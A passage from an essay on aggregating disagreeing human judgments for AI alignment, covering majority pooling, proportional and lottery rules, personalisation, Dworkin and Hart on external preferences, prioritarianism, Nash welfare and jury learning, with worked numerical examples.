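Pooling can make judgments about a minority's posts worse even when each annotator is right more often than not overall. Suppose 70 per cent of posts are in ordinary English, which each annotator judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent are in a dialect that most annotators don't know, and each annotator judges these correctly 30 per cent of the time. A single annotator is then right about 65 per cent of all posts. A majority vote of 101 annotators is right about almost every ordinary post and wrong about almost every dialect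 post, so its accuracy levels off at about 70 per cent. Pooling improves average accuracy, but people who write in the dialect would be better off with a single annotator chosen at random. Condorcet's jury theorem fails here because the annotators struggle with the same posts, so their mistakes aren't independent. Shared instructions, or screening for annotators who agree with each other, can have the same effect.

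Condorcet's argument also does not apply if the question has no correct answer. People may all know the relevant facts and still disagree about whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians.

### Giving the minority a share of the decisions

Some remedies give certain people's judgements more weight. Jury learning lets a developer choose whose judgements will decide a case, and MaxMin-RLHF trains a model for the group that does worst. Other remedies leave the weights unchanged and change how the developer uses the answers.

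The simplest alternative to pooling is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random for each decision and follows her preference. A minority of 20 per cent then wins 20 per cent of disputes on average. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report has no effect unless she is picked, and then she gets whatever she reported. Feffer and colleagues compare this with taking the median weight for each feature, which also removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model but lets the majority win every dispute. They note the standard complaint that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance, particularly for important decisions.

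A lottery can also be worse for everyone than a compromise. If the university picked a student at random and gave the whole group her favourite version of the adviser, it would choose A 80 per cent of the time and D 20 per cent. A richer student's expected welfare would be 65 and a poorer student's 12.8, compared with 69 and 20 under version B. Both groups would prefer B to the lottery, but B could never win because it is nobody's first choice.

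Ordinary comparison data don't contain enough information to run such a lottery, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies *a*, *b*, *c* in that order and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them *b*, *a*, *c* and the other half the reverse. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair, but nobody in the first puts *b* first and nobody in the second puts *a* first. A developer with only the pooled comparisons can't tell which population it has. Kim and colleagues propose working out which populations could have produced the data, then training the model to produce each reply at least roughly as often as people might rank it first. This protects minorities from disappearing, but like the lottery, it ignores people's second choices.

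*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) looks for compromises over a series of decisions in which people mark every option they approve of. If the most popular option always wins, a fixed group of 51 per cent can get its way in every round. The paper studies three rules that aim to guarantee that a group of 20 per cent who always agree will get their way in about 20 per cent of the decisions.

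One of these rules, *Sequential Phragmén*, treats each decision as a burden that its supporters share. In every round it picks the option that minimizes the largest burden on any one person. Suppose 80 people always oppose 20 others. After three decisions in the majority's favour, each of the 80 carries a burden of 3/80. A fourth would raise that to 4/80, or 1/20, which is also what each of the 20 would carry after one decision in their favour. Over five rounds, the majority therefore gets four decisions and the minority gets one. The formal guarantee is weaker than this example suggests, because it requires only that at least one member of the group approves of each of those decisions, and that member can differ each time. Other rules give a stronger guarantee, but one requires the number of rounds in advance and another requires everyone's votes in advance.

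Approval voting would also help the students. If the richer students approve of A and B, and the poorer ones approve of B, C and D, then B has everyone's support and wins. This result depends on which options people consider good enough to approve. If the richer students approve only of A, no option has everyone's support.

To answer Feffer and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues returned to the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate model on each country's answers and had the models vote on new crashes. Unless the models' preferences were already very similar, proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally than a single model trained on all the countries' answers. Chandak and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they counted each country as one voter, whatever its population.

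Proportional rules can give a minority its fair share of decisions but less than its fair share of welfare, because they count each decision only as approved or not, regardless of how much is at stake. A minority could win several disputes about tone and lose the one about a grant that would have kept its members at university. These rules also protect every minority whose members agree with each other, including one that wants a chatbot to insult other people. If 20 per cent of users approve of such insults, a strictly proportional rule requires the chatbot to produce some.

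### Giving each user a different model

When people want different things for themselves, a developer may not have to choose between them. Gârbacea describes a case where 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications. A single style of answer would disappoint one group, but a model that adapts to each user can satisfy both. In the student example, giving A to the richer students and D to the poorer ones would give a total welfare of 80 × 70 + 20 × 44 = 6,480, compared with 5,920 for B, the best single version. A utilitarian and the poorer students would both welcome this.

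Personalising a chatbot for each user is becoming practical, because developers can store small adjustments to a shared model instead of a full copy for each person. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on a benchmark for personalised writing and similar tasks. These results are evidence that models can adapt to people, but not that people's lives go better as a result. A student who doesn't know about the grant may still teach her own chatbot to give her the list of loans, and someone who likes flattery may get more of it. To adapt well, the chatbot would also have to know or infer that a student is poor. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer financial status and other sensitive facts from apparently harmless preferences.

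Personalisation can't settle what a model should do when its output affects someone other than the user. A passenger might prefer a car that always sacrifices pedestrians, but the pedestrians would have no say in that setting. Similarly, a user who sees nothing demeaning in a joke could have a personal chatbot write more jokes like it, and the people they demean would read them online. Gârbacea therefore limits personalisation to things like style and level of detail, and argues that rules on factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties must be the same for everyone. Developers still need a way to choose those rules when people disagree about them.

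Even advice that looks private can affect others. Suppose students can apply to a small hardship fund, and each student's chatbot serves only its own user. The richer students' chatbots will encourage them to apply, and some poorer students will lose their grants to students who need the money less.

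## Should a preference that others be excluded count at all?

A majority can override a minority because it is larger or because it fails to notice a harm, but sometimes it wants the minority excluded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even people who favour aligning AI with human preferences see antisocial preferences as a challenge. Better measurement won't solve this problem, because some people enjoy excluding others and an accurate measure of welfare would include their enjoyment.

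Suppose a club with 90 members is deciding whether to admit ten applicants. Each member would lose 0.5 points of welfare from crowding, and each applicant would gain 15, so admission wins by 150 points to 45. Now suppose each member would also gain 2 points from the exclusion itself. Exclusion is then worth 2.5 points to each member and wins by 225 to 150. It would win with any number of such members above 60.

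Amartya Sen gave an example that challenges the view that outcomes should be judged by welfare alone. A government can tax a rich person to help a poor one, or it can let the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose each person would end up with the same welfare under either policy. A utilitarian must then rate the two outcomes as equally good, and so must someone who gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off.

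### Personal and external preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving *external preferences* out of the sum. These are preferences about which goods or opportunities other people get, while *personal preferences* are about which ones you get yourself. If a law school excludes black applicants, a white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. In the club, the members' dislike of crowding is personal, and their pleasure in keeping the applicants out is external.

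The line between personal and external preferences can be hard to draw. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that if a "good" can be anything a person wants, every external preference can be redescribed as a personal one. A club member who wants certain people excluded could say that he wants, for himself, a club without them. Dworkin dealt with some of these cases by treating personal preferences that depend on prejudice, such as a white person's wish for white company, as external.

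Dworkin thought utilitarianism was attractive mainly because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, an applicant's chances depend on how much other people need the space and on how much they like or respect him. Dworkin argued that a government that decides this way fails to treat the applicant with equal concern and respect.

He also called it double counting. Suppose some residents of a town want a swimming pool, and others who never swim want the swimmers to have one. The swimmers' wish then seems to enter the sum twice, once through their own preferences and again through their neighbours'. People with many well-wishers would get more weight than people with none.

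### Is anyone's preference counted twice?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992) that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the town, he says, each swimmer and each non-swimmer counts once, and ignoring the non-swimmers would be "undercounting", which is just as unfair.

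Hart also mentions the 1967 reform of the English law against homosexual acts. The support of heterosexuals with nothing to gain may well have secured the reform. If so, it is hard to see how its opponents could complain that counting those people's views treated anyone unequally.

The charge of double counting fits hostile preferences even less well, because they oppose what someone wants instead of adding support to it. Dworkin's deeper claim was that a defeat caused by such preferences treats the losers as inferior. Hart denies this, because the losers may simply have too few supporters, and in a working democracy they can try to win more. He accepts that prejudice can turn a majority into a bloc that never listens, but he thinks the wrong then lies in what the majority wants, not in the fact that it concerns other people.

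Hart is right about the arithmetic. The club's total of 225 includes each member once, so it follows the rule that everyone counts for one. But the members in this example do want to exclude people simply because of who they are, and Hart's reply doesn't show that a utilitarian should help them do it.

### Dworkin's answer

Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was only meant to summarise his argument. He restated it with the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to get more of what they want, and Jews less, just because of who they are. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so it implies that the Nazi's view is false. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian therefore cannot treat that view as just another preference to satisfy.

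Chang sides with Dworkin about external preferences but finds two problems with this argument. It would exclude every preference based on a rival moral theory, including egalitarian theories such as Rawls's. It also doesn't show that counting the Nazi's preference is contradictory. A utilitarian can think a belief is false and still count the satisfaction people get from it, much as an atheist can count the comfort other people find in prayer. Chang thinks this position is consistent but awkward, since the utilitarian sacrifices some people's interests to views she rejects, simply because those views are popular.

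The argument also doesn't cover favouritism. A member who is merely fonder of people like himself isn't asserting any moral theory, so a utilitarian has nothing to declare false. Chang argues more simply that both this member's preference and the Nazi's should be left out because they come from unequal concern, while utilitarianism begins from equal concern for everyone. A utilitarian who thinks the point is to show people equal concern can accept this, but one who thinks the point is to make people's lives go as well as possible has no obvious reason to leave out a pleasure because of where it came from.

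### Filtering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term *laundering preferences* for ignoring some preferences before adding up the rest. He argued that the reasons for doing so can come from the logic of the decision process. If we add up preferences because everyone's wants matter, we have a reason to ignore a preference that someone's wants should not matter.

Harsanyi at first excluded only preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and kept those that came from affection for family and friends. He thought our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his malicious preferences don't count. Harsanyi later came to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all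 external preferences.

Reducing the weight of hostile preferences isn't enough, as Chang notes, because a large enough majority could still prevail. If each member's pleasure in exclusion counted for a tenth of its real size, it would be worth 0.2 points, and 751 members would outweigh the ten applicants even with no crowding.

The two filters give different results in the club, depending on the members' motives. The table shows which choice wins and by how much. The applicants gain 15 points each in the first two cases but only 4 each in the third, where 30 of the members would also gain a point each from seeing them welcomed.

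| Members' motive | Count everything | Ignore hostile preferences | Ignore all external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 dislike the applicants (2 points each) | Exclude, 225–150 | Admit, 150–45 | Admit, 150–45 |
| All 90 like to see places kept for people like themselves (2 points each) | Exclude, 225–150 | Exclude, 225–150 | Admit, 150–45 |
| 30 want the applicants to feel welcome (1 point each) | Admit, 70–45 | Admit, 70–45 | Exclude, 45–40 |

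Harsanyi's original filter lets favouritism through, which can exclude the applicants as effectively as hatred. Dworkin's filter stops favouritism but also removes the majority's concern for the minority. A defender of Dworkin could reply that the 30 kind members change the result only because they care more about the applicants than about the members. Someone who cared equally about all 100 people would want whatever was best overall, so ignoring her concern wouldn't change the result. But the kind members may have a moral reason for taking the applicants' side, perhaps that other clubs have already turned them away, and Dworkin's filter removes that reason too.

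Ignoring people's preferences about others can even interfere with how they run their own lives. Dworkin would also ignore the preference of someone who wants less for himself so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who ignored the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling would have a reason to make them recycle less. He proposes counting people's moral convictions about their own lives and ignoring only those about how others should live.

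### Rights that settle the matter in advance

A right protects people by taking some questions out of the sum. Dworkin thought of rights partly as a practical substitute for filtering out external preferences, because a vote mixes them with personal preferences and officials can't separate the two afterwards. A constitution should therefore protect the liberties that external preferences are most likely to defeat, such as free speech and free choice in sexual relationships.

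In "Is There a Right to Pornography?" (1981), Dworkin proposed a *right to moral independence*, under which people should not lose liberties or opportunities just because officials or fellow citizens think their views about how to live are ignoble or wrong. Under this right, a government could ban pornography if reading it in private led to significantly more violent crime, but not on the grounds that most people find it degrading or are upset that their neighbours read it.

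Hart objected that if rights exist only to counteract prejudice, the list of rights depends on which prejudices happen to be common. As a society became more tolerant of homosexuality, the right to a homosexual relationship would disappear. Dworkin's argument also doesn't protect people from a tyrant who doesn't claim to follow the majority or promote general welfare. Hart allowed that Dworkin could defend the argument as good enough for present-day Western democracies.

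Hart's more serious objection is that people can also lose important liberties to other people's personal preferences. If the club had more than 300 members, crowding alone would outweigh the applicants' 150 points. That may be a fair reason for a tennis club to turn people away, but if the club were instead the only school in town, ten children would have no school even if the filter removed all hostility.

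Hart therefore thought that some liberties need protection because of their importance in human life, whatever the reasons for restricting them. T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view in another essay in Nino's anthology. He argues that a minority's right to religious freedom doesn't depend on how fervently the majority wants to spread its own practices, or on how lukewarm the minority is about religion. This approach protects the minority more firmly, but someone has to decide which liberties are important enough, a controversy Dworkin had hoped to avoid.

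### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. This is a much weaker demand than maximising total welfare. In "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970), Sen illustrated the conflict with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man with lewder tastes, whom we can call Prude and Lewd.

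Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does. We then have three rankings:

- "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it", because this is Lewd's decision and he wants to read it.
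- "Nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it", because this is Prude's decision and he doesn't want to.
- "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it", because both men prefer it.

The rankings form a circle, so there is no best outcome. Any choice either overrides one man's decision about his own reading or rejects a preference that both men share. Sen proved that no rule can find a best outcome for every possible set of preferences while always following unanimous preferences and giving at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

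Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule. Another response is to filter out the external preferences, since the two men agree only because each cares about what the other reads. If we consider only what each wants to read himself, Lewd wants the book and Prude doesn't. Lewd then gets it and the circle disappears, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use this point to argue that anyone who holds a principle of fairness that gives weight to anything besides welfare must sometimes favour a rule that makes everybody worse off. Chang replies that a theory can give unanimous preferences priority and apply its principles of fairness only when people disagree. It can also allow people to give up their rights, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to.

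This works well for the club, because the applicants haven't agreed to their own exclusion. It works less well for the book, since somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading it. A developer also can't treat agreement among labellers as a waiver of anyone else's rights.

### Can a developer tell why someone gave an answer?

Both filters depend on knowing people's motives, and a comparison label doesn't record them. A richer student who prefers version A of the university's chatbot may like its shorter answers, or she may think that poor students don't belong at the university.

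Applying the filter to the students could also make the result worse, because although it is meant to protect minorities, it would remove the votes that protected the poorer students. B narrowly beat A with the votes of 31 richer students who thought it fairer, which is an external preference. If the university ignored their votes, A would win by 49 to 20, and if it replaced them with votes for those students' own interests, A would win by 80 to 20.

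The university could ask people for their reasons, but they may not know them. Dworkin makes this point about people who object to pornographic displays in the street. Some may not want to see nudity on the way to the grocer. Others are ashamed of their own interest or resent what their neighbours are getting away with. Even a person's hopes for his children's attitudes to sex are partly moral. Dworkin doubts that anyone could separate these motives well enough to know how much of the objection would remain without the moral condemnation.

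People may also lie if they know the developer will ignore hostile reasons. If every club member claimed to lose 2.5 points from crowding instead of 0.5, all 225 points would pass through either filter as a personal preference.

A fixed rule avoids this problem. The developer could require the chatbot to give people the same help whatever their religion, regardless of what the labellers prefer. The developer then wouldn't have to find out whether a labeller chose an unhelpful reply to a Muslim user because of its style or because of the user's faith. But the rule would protect only the interests it covers, and the developer would still need a way to settle the many other disagreements.

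### The case for counting everything

A utilitarian can insist that the members' pleasure is real and that ignoring it makes the total inaccurate. Harsanyi's argument for equal weight seems to support this view. His observer has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, with that person's tastes. She therefore has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 2.5 points from exclusion and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 15 from admission. Her expected gain is 2.25 points from exclusion and 1.5 from admission, so she chooses exclusion. Harsanyi had to restrict which tastes count to get a different answer.

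The utilitarian may already have a reason to ignore some external preferences. If a member wants the applicants kept out but never learns what the club decided, it is doubtful that their exclusion improves his life, just as the stranger's recovery did not improve Parfit's life. But this reason doesn't apply to a member who knows about the exclusion and enjoys it.

She can also say that the example leaves out most of the consequences. Being rejected out of contempt is painful, and if that pain takes more than 7.5 points from each applicant, on top of the lost membership, admission has the higher total again. The members' hostility might also fade once they got to know the applicants. If the figures are for one year, and a year of mixing would end the hostility, admission is 75 points worse in the first year but 105 points better in the second, so it is ahead after two years.

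In a bolder defence, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such intense desires. He argued that our moral intuitions developed for ordinary life, so they are a poor guide to fantastic cases.

Chang replies that the example doesn't need fantastically intense preferences, only a large enough majority. Harsanyi made the same point about Nazis. Chang adds that in more ordinary cases, such as immigration restrictions or laws against homosexuality, a modest amount of prejudice could tip a close decision. He also finds it implausible that the wrongness of persecution should depend on whether the persecutors' feelings might change.

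A utilitarian could still support a fixed rule against acting on hostile preferences, because officials and developers will often misjudge how strong these preferences are, and counting them gives people a reason to exaggerate their hatred. She could support the rule even if she counts the pleasure people take in excluding others when she judges the results. But if she were certain that the club's figures were complete and that breaking the rule would have no other effects, she would have to say that keeping the ten applicants out was the better result.

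## Should people who are worse off, or more affected, count for more?

A utilitarian would choose version B of the university's chatbot over version C, because under C the richer students would lose more welfare in total than the poorer students would gain. A critic who prefers C needs a reason to think that a point of welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

### The priority view

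Derek Parfit gave such a reason in his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?". He started from Thomas Nagel's case of a couple with two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. They can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Many people still think the parents have a strong reason to choose the city.

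One explanation is that inequality between the children is bad. Another, from Parfit, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He called this the priority view, now known as *prioritarianism*. On this view, the disabled child's claim doesn't depend on having a luckier sibling. Parfit compared it to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard even if nobody lived lower down.

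The two explanations differ when making people equal helps nobody. Suppose a fault in version A brought the richer students down from 70 to 5 and left the poorer students at 5. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the fault improved things in one respect, even if she thinks it made them far worse overall, while a prioritarian doesn't think it improved them in any respect.

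Philosophers such as Nils Holtug and Matthew Adler developed this idea into a way of ranking outcomes. The score for the group is

$$W = f(w_1)+f(w_2)+\dots+f(w_n)$$

where $w_i$ is each person's welfare. The function *f* always rises, so every gain counts for something, but its curve flattens, so the same gain counts for less when it goes to someone better off. If *f* is the square root, raising a student from 5 to 20 adds 2.24 to the score, while raising one from 55 to 70 adds only 0.95. The four versions of the chatbot then score 7.14, 7.54, 7.60 and 6.69 per student, so C wins. D loses because it would give each poorer student only two more points than C and cost each richer student 17.

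In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), Adler defends this formula from conditions that a ranking of outcomes should meet. Two outcomes should rank equally if the only difference is that people swap places. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody should rank higher. Moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one should be an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. People whose welfare is the same in both outcomes should not affect the ranking. A ranking that meets these conditions and has no sudden jumps must follow a sum of this form.

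Egalitarians often reject the condition about unaffected people, because they care how each person is doing compared with everyone else. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models, and scored them by multiplying a measure of efficiency by a measure of equality, which breaks this condition. Most of the models put efficiency first. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple rule that gave the next task to whichever recipient had received the fewest scored 36.5. "Welfare" here meant only the number of tasks a small model received, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would treat people.

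### From the average to the worst-off

A prioritarian still has to decide how sharply *f* should bend. Economists often use a family of functions with a single setting, α, and Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply it to RLHF:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At α = 1, the score is the ordinary average, which a utilitarian would use for a fixed population. At α = ½, it ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of everyone's welfare. As α approaches 0, it becomes the *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of everyone's welfare. This is also called *Nash welfare*, after John Nash's work on bargaining, and is distinct from Nash learning. As α falls toward negative infinity, the score approaches the welfare of the worst-off person, which the *maximin* rule maximizes.

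The table gives the score of each version of the chatbot. The last column shows how much more a tiny gain counts for a student at 5 than for one at 70.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Extra weight at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 57.0 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 44.8 | none |
| Square root (α = ½) | 51.0 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 44.8 | 3.7 times |
| Nash welfare (α = 0) | 41.3 | 53.9 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 14 times |
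| α = −1 | 19.4 | 46.3 | 56.6 | 44.8 | 196 times |
| Maximin | 5 | 20 | 42 | 44 | unlimited |

C comes first for every α from about 0.69 down to about −25, so people who disagree widely about α can still agree on C. Where the choice does depend on α, the economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket may help. If some welfare spills as you carry it from a richer person to a poorer one, how much could you lose before the transfer stopped being worthwhile? Someone who accepts Nash welfare would take up to 14 tiny units from a student at 70 to give one to a student at 5.

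Nash welfare also has a practical advantage, because its ranking of outcomes stays the same if we multiply one person's welfare by a positive constant in every outcome. When a developer estimates welfare from students' choices, a student's estimated welfare can be multiplied by an unknown amount that depends on how sure the student is of their answers. This could change which outcome a utilitarian chooses, but it wouldn't change the Nash welfare ranking, as long as the developer knows where zero is on each student's welfare scale.

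### Being worse off, having more at stake and knowing more

Weighting people by their stakes is closer to utilitarianism than to prioritarianism. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Suppose the university gives each student one vote for every point of welfare she stands to gain or lose. B beats A by 300 votes to 80. B also beats C, by 560 to 440, because the votes now reproduce the utilitarian totals. To choose C, the university would have to give a poorer student's point more weight than a richer student's.

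Knowledge is a different reason again, because it concerns whose judgement to trust and not whose welfare matters. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a yes-or-no question in 1982. If people's mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, someone who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An annotator who recognises insults correctly 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, regardless of anyone's income or happiness. The more accurate annotator should therefore outvote five of the less accurate ones, but not six.

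A wealthy barrister targeted by antisemitic posts has a lot at stake in how a filter treats them and may spot allusions that others miss, but she may also be better off than most of the annotators. A homeless man with no connection to the posts has a claim to priority when the university hands out grants, but no special claim to judge those posts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom a harm would affect most directly, and present this as a prioritarian approach. They also note that these people tend to know more about the harm. The proposal is prioritarian only if the people it favours are worse off and get extra weight for that reason. Choosing them may still be a good idea because they are more affected or know more, but those reasons sometimes favour different annotators.

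It is also not always clear who is most affected. A filter for offensive language affects both the people whom posts insult and the people whose posts it removes, including speakers of a dialect that annotators misread. Having a large stake also doesn't make someone impartial. Landlords may have a lot to lose from a chatbot's advice to tenants about their rights, which is a reason to count the landlords' losses but doesn't justify letting them decide whether the advice is accurate.

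### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) required developers to state whose judgements a filter should follow. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments from a data set in which 17,280 people had rated toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. Their model learned to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment.

The developer then describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system picks matching people at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times and uses the median result. The developer can also reserve some seats for people connected with the topic, such as women when a comment is about sexual harassment.

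The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives each comment a single score. Given the annotators' demographic groups but not their identities, the model was off by 0.81. Much of the disagreement was therefore between members of the same group, so filling a seat by race or gender doesn't determine how the person in it will rate a comment.

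To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries that 16 of them chose. The original annotators were 74 per cent white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Compared with a standard filter, these juries changed 13.6 per cent of decisions on average. Annotators had disagreed more than usual about the comments whose classification changed. The average error in predicting the jurors' own ratings fell from 1.05 points to 0.62.

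Moderators cited knowledge, disadvantage and stakes as reasons for increasing a group's voice, and some gave more than one. Seven mentioned the group's knowledge or experience of the issue, six mentioned past harm or marginalisation, and four said that the sample comments targeted it.

The experiment shows that the choice of jury makes a real difference, but not that the new decisions were better, because nobody measured whether they prevented harm or removed innocent posts. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist filter. They recommend publishing the make-up of a jury so that others can challenge it. Publishing it is more open than hiding the choice in a majority vote, although the jurors are only predictions and never discuss a case.

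### Do people who suffer a harm know more about it?

If a developer favours a group for its knowledge, it matters whether the group's members know more. The philosopher Lidal Dror thinks oppressed people tend to understand oppression better, because they have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to pay attention. But in a passage that Vanello (2025) quotes in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Dror argues that the features that make oppression wrong are largely objective, such as unequal treatment and limits on freedom. Outsiders can in principle learn about these, so he thinks they are often to blame for their ignorance. On this view, an attentive outsider could be a better annotator than an inattentive member of the oppressed group.

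Vanello agrees that outsiders are responsible for learning about oppression, but thinks being wronged also gives a person an understanding that outsiders can't acquire. The victim has to make sense of her life as that of someone who was wronged, and the pain of doing so is part of what makes the act wrong. A historian may know more than a survivor about how the Holocaust came about, but we couldn't simply replace the survivor's testimony with the historian's account. This is a good argument for interviewing the people a harm affects, but a weaker one for giving them extra votes on whether a comment is "toxic", because they can't express this kind of understanding in a vote.

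Experience alone may not be enough. Briana Toole, whose work Vanello also discusses, argues that people gain knowledge of a wrong by comparing their experiences and working out concepts together. Paid annotators who label comments separately have little chance to do this. Tilton and Toole also object to habitually deferring to marginalised people, because it stops those with more power from developing their own understanding.

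Group membership can still be useful when a developer has no better evidence of what someone knows. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, an essay on when to seek evidence from oppressed people, allows that social position can stand in for sources of knowledge we can't observe. A developer might do better to test annotators on posts whose meaning is already clear, and give more weight to those who do well. But if the people who decide the right answers miss the same insults as the majority, the developer will give the most weight to annotators who miss them too.

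### Putting the weights into training

Zhong and colleagues record which person or group made each comparison, so that the developer can choose a welfare function afterwards. This matters if, for example, half the population values three replies at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are evenly split on every pair. Each reply has an average value of ½, so even a utilitarian who knew the values would be indifferent. Nash welfare is highest for the middle reply, which gives both groups ½, while each of the others gives one group nothing.

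Zhong and colleagues' method estimates a separate reward function for each group, but assumes that all the groups care about some combination of the same few underlying features. Comparisons from one group can therefore help the developer estimate the other groups' reward functions. To allow for errors, the method considers all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, finds each possible chatbot's lowest Nash welfare among them, and picks the chatbot for which that figure is highest. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a bound on the remaining loss of welfare shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per group, so four times as much data would halve the bound.

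The method gives each group the same weight, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a moral choice. If the university treated its richer and poorer students as two groups, each poorer student would count four times as much as each richer one, because there are fewer of them. Even the plain average would then favour C, by 52 to 44.5 for B. Equal group weighting isn't prioritarian, though, because a small group of rich students would get the same advantage.

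Welfare functions can also guide which data to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses a language model to guess people's preferences and can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real answers. Their method estimates the value of asking person *i* another question as roughly

$$\text{expected correction} \times v_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

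Here $U_i$ measures how accurately the data represent her preferences, $v_i$ is any extra weight the developer gives her, and ε is a small constant. When ρ is below 1, the last factor gives more weight to people whose preferences the data represent poorly. The method picks the most valuable question, updates the score of the person asked, and repeats.

In simulations on four collections of invented people, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the guesses, doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, and set ρ at −5. Compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, the favoured tenth's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points and the overall average fell by 0.1 to 0.2. Accuracy also fell slightly in most of the collections for the tenth whom the data represented worst. Favouring a chosen group can therefore take weight away from the people who most need it. Even at ρ = −5, someone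 with an accuracy of 0.77 gets only about a quarter more weight than someone at 0.82, much less than the doubling given to the favoured group.

Training on these data produced 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that a full set of real answers would have given. Finding the wrong guesses mattered more than deciding whom to favour, because the choice of weights hardly affected the trained models. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues tested this, changing the weights moved each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points for people already in the data.

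The method also defines "utility" as accuracy rather than welfare. It could therefore rank a rich person with unusual tastes among the worst off, and a poor student whose low expectations are easy to predict among the best off.

### Labels don't show how well off people are

A prioritarian needs to know people's levels of welfare as well as their gains. We can't learn the levels from comparisons, even if people answer perfectly. A poorer student who gains 15 points from B might be going from 5 to 20 or from 85 to 100, and her choices would be the same either way.

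The mathematics of RLHF has the same gap. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep it positive, and acknowledge that this constant can change which chatbot maximises welfare, even though it doesn't affect the comparisons. If we add 200 to every student's welfare under every version, all the differences stay the same, so the students' choices do too. But the Nash scores are now 258.4 for B and 257.9 for C, so B wins.

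A developer could look elsewhere for evidence of how well off people are, such as their income, health or own reports of how their lives are going. But self-reports can mislead when people have learned to expect little, and a rich person may be miserable. Rough evidence could still be enough in the students' case, since C wins over a wide range of settings. The university would have to collect it separately, though, and students might reasonably not want a chatbot company to know how poor or unhappy they are.

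### One person's risk

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that prioritarianism goes wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose someone has an even chance of developing a severe condition, which would leave her with a well-being of 10, or a mild one, which would leave her at 60. You must choose a treatment before anyone knows which condition she will develop. One treatment would raise her from 10 to 20 if the condition is severe, and the other would raise her from 60 to 70 if it is mild. Each gives her an expected gain of 5.

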